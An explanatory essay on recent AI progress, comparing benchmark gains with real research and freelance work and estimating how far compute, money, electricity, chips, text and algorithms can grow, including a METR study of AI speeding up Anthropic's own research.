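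| Model | Round | ECI | Average score on Epoch's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | roughly level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |

If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's model gained around five index points, equivalent to about one doubling of the time horizon, but got no better at Epoch's work. Anthropic's model gained eight points and got much better at that work. One update from each company is limited evidence, but it suggests that a model can improve on a benchmark without improving at a job.

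Two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre, but on research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias limits how much repeated attempts can help, since something has to pick the best one.

AI agents still fall short of professionals on most freelance projects, but they are improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index consists of real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index launched, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Better supporting software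 accounts for an unknown part of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that projects like these are self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that a model could do a whole job.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how often the company's agents finish the tasks that its own researchers give them. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

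The averages combine very different success rates across tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives success rates of 72% for technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train.

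Epoch's staff marked tasks against a rubric, but nobody did that for these tasks. A September OpenAI report under the same title explained that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and that the success figures left out uncertain outcomes. If uncertain outcomes are more often failures, leaving them out inflates the success figures. People had also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before that report. OpenAI updated the method for November, when it reported what agents did on their own.

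OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, which could distort the trend in either direction. The success rate will rise if researchers learn what agents are good at and send them more of it, and fall if they come to trust agents with harder work.

### Whether the charts overstate real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that charts based on METR's time horizons are badly misleading about real work because they make agents look far more capable than they are. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from the ECI are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as Naam's estimates.

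Much of this gap probably comes from how people estimate the hours a task takes. METR times people who are new to a task, and on METR's own code such people took 5 to 18 times as long as its staff. If OpenAI and Google had their own staff in mind when they estimated task lengths, correcting for this leaves a gap of about two- to eightfold. Real work is also messier than a benchmark, with vague instructions and no automatic check at the end. Naam thinks benchmark designers tend to choose clearly defined tasks because they need clear pass marks.

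If horizons double every four months, agents would make up an eightfold gap in a year, so a gap of fixed size would not matter much for long. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than projected in the charts.

OpenAI's own percentages allow a rough check. Suppose that success falls with the logarithm of task length along METR's logistic curve, and that the two groups of tasks take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale). Fitting the curve to each month's two figures gives:

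| | March | October | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, and Epoch's by 14 a year since late 2024. At five points per doubling, time horizons should double every 3.7 to 4.3 months. Horizons on real work have almost kept up with that pace at 50% success, but at 80% they have fallen far behind, as Naam says.

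The 80% row is the less certain of the two because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But reliability might still lag, because unclear instructions or broken tools can make requests fail whatever their length. If 15% fail this way, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, and its size depends on how many there were.

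The charts can be reasonably defended. They show how models do on well-specified tasks, and Naam accepts that they may be accurate about that. OpenAI's September report also found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which would hold success rates down even as the agents improved. And agents that often fail can still be very useful. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation that found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

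The two sides are partly measuring different things. When someone can easily check the result and try again, the 50% horizon is the better guide, and it is growing about as fast as the charts imply. Naam's criticism holds for work that nobody will check, where the 80% horizon is more relevant but may still be too lenient.

### What might be holding these abilities back

One explanation is that models lack suitable data or feedback. Reinforcement learning depends on scoring attempts, and no tool scores the clarity of a chart or the choice of an experiment the way a proof checker scores a proof. If this is the cause, lagging abilities should improve in jumps, whenever developers find a way to teach them, and tasks with clear right answers should stay ahead. The second prediction fits Epoch's results, where models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at tasks that required judgement.

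Robotics shows the kind of jump that the explanation predicts. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, according to the Hindustan Times. But the model also improved on tasks that Anthropic had never explicitly trained it to do, so task-specific practice can't fully explain the jump. OpenAI's figure of 25% for serving code also fits the explanation poorly, since programs are among the easiest things to test. The figure may be low because the company's internal systems hardly appear in any training text.

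Another possibility is that models already have the ability but people fail to bring it out, which researchers call weak elicitation. If so, the same model should do much better with clearer instructions, better tools or a larger budget. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a generous trial in which researchers gave agents six days, computing resources and thousands of dollars of credit to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both results.

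Both agents left more than half of their credit unspent, although they could see their usage and had instructions to use all their credit. A larger budget would therefore not have helped them. They dropped their most ambitious aims within a day. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts and made many of the objections that the human experts made later, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach to the question.

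Epoch AI found something similar with the card game Earthborne Rangers. Players build a deck before they start, and the agents tried very few of the 32 broad deck types. Newer models showed no clear improvement. The agents still struggled after Epoch gave them an explicit strategy guide. In these two trials, better help did not bring out much hidden ability, though weak elicitation may explain some failures elsewhere.

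The most pessimistic explanation is that language models lack something that scaling can't supply. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* sets out the views of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. LeCun thinks a system designed to predict the next token won't reach human-level intelligence through scale alone. He proposes one that compresses sights and sounds into an abstract model of the world. A second system would act, learn from the consequences and use the world model to try out actions in advance. An early version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, let a robot move objects it had not seen before.

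Sutskever's doubts are less about one particular design. He calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and thinks progress now depends on new research ideas, tested on very large computers. He has also said models generalise far less well than people.

Driving is an example of what worries both of them. A learner in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving before getting a licence, perhaps 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as far, plus billions more in simulation. The comparison somewhat understates the learner's preparation, because the learner has already spent about 16 years watching how objects and people move, in a body that evolution shaped for the purpose.

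Models have so far not plateaued in physical skills or in learning from little experience, although LeCun's view implies that they should, however large they become. On RoboDojo, a test of physical control, Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically to control robots. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in unfamiliar environments that it has to explore and work out. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, even though sceptics expected learning from few actions to be hard.

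According to Mantell and Stewart, within six months models went from struggling to win the card game Slay the Spire at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of games, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The gap is large, but nothing suggests that it is permanent.

LeCun could fairly answer that these systems are no longer scaled-up language models in the sense he meant, since they also learn from images and from trial and error. But his prediction would then apply only to a method that no leading company now relies on alone. The missing-data explanation currently fits the trends best. It suggests that compute helps mainly by allowing new rounds of training with new kinds of practice, and much less by letting a finished model think longer.

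### Above and below people at once

In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defines artificial general intelligence as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies, and calls it "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He says these gaps are harder to describe than they used to be because they are no longer simple errors.

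Because machines' abilities are uneven, there may never be a single moment when they overtake human cognition. A machine would show qualitative superiority if it reached even one insight that people could never reach, even if it still made mistakes when counting chairs. To replace a person, however, it would usually need all of the job's essential skills. If a job requires five skills, an agent that performs four perfectly and manages the fifth a quarter of the time will finish a quarter of the work, and further gains in the first four will not raise that share.

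The weak skill may be as basic as understanding a request. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. A person who supplies the missing skill can get far more from such a model than it achieves alone, and OpenAI's researchers describe their own work in roughly this way. They credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though some pretraining researchers developed ideas together with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher still felt they were better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

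## How much further resources can grow

According to the two Chinchilla fits, halving a language model's avoidable error takes roughly 50 to 90 times as much training compute. At recent rates of growth, training compute would increase by that much within a few years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. If compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, it takes $\ln F / \ln g$ years to grow by a factor of $F$.

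| Growth per year | What grows at this rate | Years for 50 to 90 times | Years for a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | training compute of leading models | 2.4 to 2.8 | 8.6 |
| 3.6 | the same, if training runs stop getting longer | 3.1 to 3.5 | 10.9 |
| 2.5 | computing power of chips sold | 4.3 to 4.9 | 15.1 |
| 1.5 | what a fixed budget buys | 9.8 to 11.3 | 34.6 |

The last column is there because Kaplan's 2020 formula called for a millionfold increase to halve the total loss.

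### What drives the growth

The cost of training a leading model grows 3.5 times each year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance as it did the year before. Together, these would increase training compute about 5.2 times a year, which is close to its actual growth, so most of that growth comes from spending more money.

Some of the money pays for longer training. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training runs are getting about 1.4 times longer each year and could last a year by around 2029 (the 90% range is 2026 to 2036). Epoch thinks runs longer than that are unlikely under current conditions, because a rival who started later, with better chips and methods, could finish first. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6.

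That is still faster than chip sales are growing. Leading developers can manage it for a while because, as Epoch AI points out, others still control much of the world's AI compute. If one company's largest run uses 2% of all AI chips and that share grows 1.4-fold a year, it will reach 11% after five years and 58% after ten. Well before then, the company would probably have to slow to the pace of chip production. That pace has dropped from about sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

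Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the record of the task so far from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation itself. Newer chips have faster memory and faster links to other chips, so each unit of computing capacity supports about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This gain can't continue indefinitely, because calculation becomes the bottleneck again once memory keeps up with it.

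### Money, electricity, chips and text

Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. If computing power sold grows 2.5-fold annually and performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $10 trillion in four and a half years, about a twelfth of the world's present annual economic output. That would roughly pay for the 50- to 90-fold increase. The millionfold increase would take about 2,400 times today's spending, or some 20 times what the world now produces in a year. That would first require much cheaper chips or an economy that AI had made far larger.

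Spending on computing is already straining the finances of large technology companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, as of June 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on money from lenders, investors and customers. AI companies have been gaining customers quickly, which helps explain how Anthropic could spend nearly $10 billion on compute in that quarter alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

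A calculation based on electricity gives a similar answer. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips and draws roughly a gigawatt. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, so at top speed the site does about $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per joule. The largest training run on Epoch AI's public list, for the model Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. A run of that size on Colossus 2 would use about 230 gigawatt-hours if the chips reached 40% of their top speed.

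A run 50 to 90 times larger, spread over a year, would need a steady 1.3 to 2.4 gigawatts, which a site a few times the size of today's largest could supply. A run a million times larger would use more than seven years of the world's present electricity output. Even if chips became 40% more efficient every year for the 8.6 years in the table, the run would still use about five months of that output.

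Power also takes time to connect, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continues, the largest site should have about 6 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Epoch lists Meta's Hyperion for that date, with an expected 3.7 million. Someone may already be building a larger site, but one that hasn't been started probably won't be finished by then.

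Memory and packaging also limit the supply of AI chips. An AI processor needs stacks of very fast memory beside it, and a factory has to join the two on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. Few companies make the memory or do the packaging at scale, and new factories take years to build. A developer with plenty of electricity can therefore still be short of chips.

Text may be the first resource to run short. If text and parameters grow in equal proportion, a 50- to 90-fold increase in compute requires 7 to 9.5 times as much text. A developer who now trains on 30 trillion tokens would need 210 to 285 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be three times that or a third of it. A millionfold increase in compute would require a thousand times as much text,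 about 100 times the estimated stock. Developers would have to reuse text, generate it, or use the compute for reinforcement learning.

### Better algorithms

Developers can also get more from the compute they already have. Effective compute combines the two sources of progress:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = a \times C$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations actually used, and $a$ is how many times more operations an older method would have needed for the same result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, so $a$ grows nearly threefold a year. With physical compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow about 15-fold a year, and a 50- to 90-fold increase would take around a year and a half.

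Other measurements suggest slower progress. Patel and Han measured the gains from better data and from better model designs. If these gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold between 2019 and 2025, or 1.9-fold a year.

Part of the disagreement may come from the size of the models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested individual improvements on small models, added others from published work, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage is modest in small models but becomes very large as compute grows.

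How much better algorithms help depends on whether they change the scaling exponent or only the constant in front of it. Improving the constant saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, while improving the exponent saves a larger proportion as scale increases. With an exponent of 0.178, cutting the reducible loss to a tenth takes about 415,000 times the compute. Doubling the algorithm's efficiency at every scale halves the compute needed for both the starting loss and the target loss, so that ratio doesn't change. Raising the exponent to 0.2 lowers the ratio to 100,000.

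Most improvements seem to change only the constant in the scaling law, not the exponent. Hestness and colleagues found this in 2017 for the designs they compared, and the MIT team found that many later innovations made little difference to scaling. The transformer is the main exception, and nobody knows when to expect another. Forecasts are therefore safer if they assume constant-factor gains, which act like extra years of hardware growth.

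Users notice algorithmic progress mostly as falling prices. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. The fastest declines cover short periods, and Epoch's later estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year is a better guide to the long run. If prices fell tenfold a year, a puzzle that cost $3,000 to solve with o3 would cost $3 after three years, which is what Ord says a person charges. Prices also include profit margins, so competition can lower them without any technical advance, and scarcity can raise them. Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute for long agent tasks to raise the price of the best models, while everyday users move to smaller models that soon match today's best.

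### Whether small models catch up

Some researchers conclude from this that the largest models are losing their advantage. Sara Hooker, who used to lead the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between compute and performance has become unreliable. Small models now often beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older BLOOM, with 176 billion.

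The example shows that training methods and data improved a great deal between the two models. It is weak evidence of how much size helps today, because the proper comparison is with a large model trained with the new methods. Small models also often learn from the outputs of large ones, so their progress depends partly on someone first paying to train a large model.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson make a more careful argument in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025). They accept that the leaders will keep using more compute, but argue that a developer with a small budget will end up close behind, because loss has a floor and each further doubling of compute reduces loss by less.

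The Chinchilla formula can illustrate this. Suppose two developers both start with a reducible loss of 0.20. One has a fixed budget, so its effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year through cheaper chips and better algorithms. The other also spends more each year, and its effective compute grows 15-fold. With an exponent of 0.178:

| Years | Fixed budget | Growing budget | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
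| 1 | 0.153 | 0.124 | 0.030 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 8.5 |

The difference in loss between large and small models grows for about three years and then shrinks, as the MIT paper argues, but the ratio keeps growing. In a chatbot, a difference of 0.012 per token would probably be imperceptible. The ratio may matter more for a task of many thousands of steps, because a model that makes an eighth as many errors per step can finish tasks about eight times as long. Loss doesn't convert neatly into errors per step, so the growing ratio is only a reason to doubt that small models will catch up at long tasks.

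The MIT group's own work on the transformer strengthens the doubt. If the most important algorithmic advances help large models more than small ones, effective compute grows faster for those who train large models, and the table overstates what a fixed budget can achieve. Small models do reliably catch up with the ability that the largest models had a year or two earlier.

### AI that speeds up AI research

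AI now does a growing share of the work of devising better algorithms, so each improvement can help produce the next. Suppose a doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months and lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next arrives in 9 months and the one after in less than 7, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. If each takes three times as much, the next arrives in 18 months and progress slows despite the extra researchers. This calculation leaves out experiments, which also need chips, so extra researchers can't run more of them on a fixed supply. METR describes a July 2026 paper that models whether such feedback could sustain itself.

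Even the first step, how much AI speeds up one person's work, has been hard to measure. In an experiment in early 2025, open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) later estimated that some of the same developers took 18% less time with newer tools, with a range from 38% less to 9% more, and that newly recruited developers took 4% less. METR thinks selection effects hide the true speed-up, which could be much larger.

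Company figures are far higher. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's staff each added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that if the code is as good as before, standard economic models still imply that researchers' output more than doubled. In one such model, output is the product of the inputs to research, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If the power for code is 1/3, eight times as much code doubles output ($8^{1/3} = 2$). Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

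In 2026 METR looked for the effect on a whole company's progress. Its researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). According to the extracts that thezvi published, they could draw on benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews.

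METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If Epoch's conversion from index scores to time horizons holds for Anthropic's version, time horizons were doubling in about half the time they took before.

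METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in progress. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the rate of progress had doubled, this would mean that it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Most of that help came from AI assisting people, which fits with OpenAI's agents still failing more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its view several times during the study.

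Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The case is also weaker with public models alone, since adding scores for unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

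The benchmark evidence has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on real work, and METR notes that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees in informal polls said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight.

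A substantial acceleration still seems more likely than not. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and tokens, and thezvi notes that its team had not expected to find an acceleration. The claim that AI caused it is much less certain, because it relies largely on evidence that readers can't see.

In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and experienced forecasters gave a threefold acceleration in effective compute a median probability of about 20%, even assuming that AI had overtaken people at month-long research projects. They expected any speed-up to come from improvements made after pretraining, and doubted that the supply of physical compute would accelerate much. That supply is still a good reason to expect limits. Epoch AI estimates that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled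 about every month. A year at that rate would multiply spending by about 4,000, and no supply of chips is growing nearly that fast.

### The energy of a single operation

Physics sets a limit that no research can remove. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

of heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature this is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Ordinary computers erase bits all the time: a circuit that adds 2 and 3 keeps the 5 and loses the record of which numbers produced it.

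At Colossus 2's efficiency, one operation takes about $6.7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules, 230 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But an operation on 16-bit numbers erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, current chips use about 230,000 times the minimum energy, and efficiency gains of 40% a year would take nearly 37 years to close the gap.

Today's kind of chip will probably stop improving well before that. Transistors need more than the minimum energy to switch reliably, and moving data along wires uses still more. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that chips made from conventional transistors could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then. Going much further would take a different technology. In principle, reversible computers could get below Landauer's bound by never erasing anything, but they would have to run slowly to save energy, and nobody has built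 one that competes with ordinary chips.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second, a figure that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, it uses $2 \times 10^{-14}$ joules per operation, about a thirtieth of what Colossus 2 uses. The data centre would then have the computing power of 1.5 million brains and the power consumption of 50 million. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could still improve enough to overtake the brain's efficiency on this measure. The brain uses thousands of times the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit.
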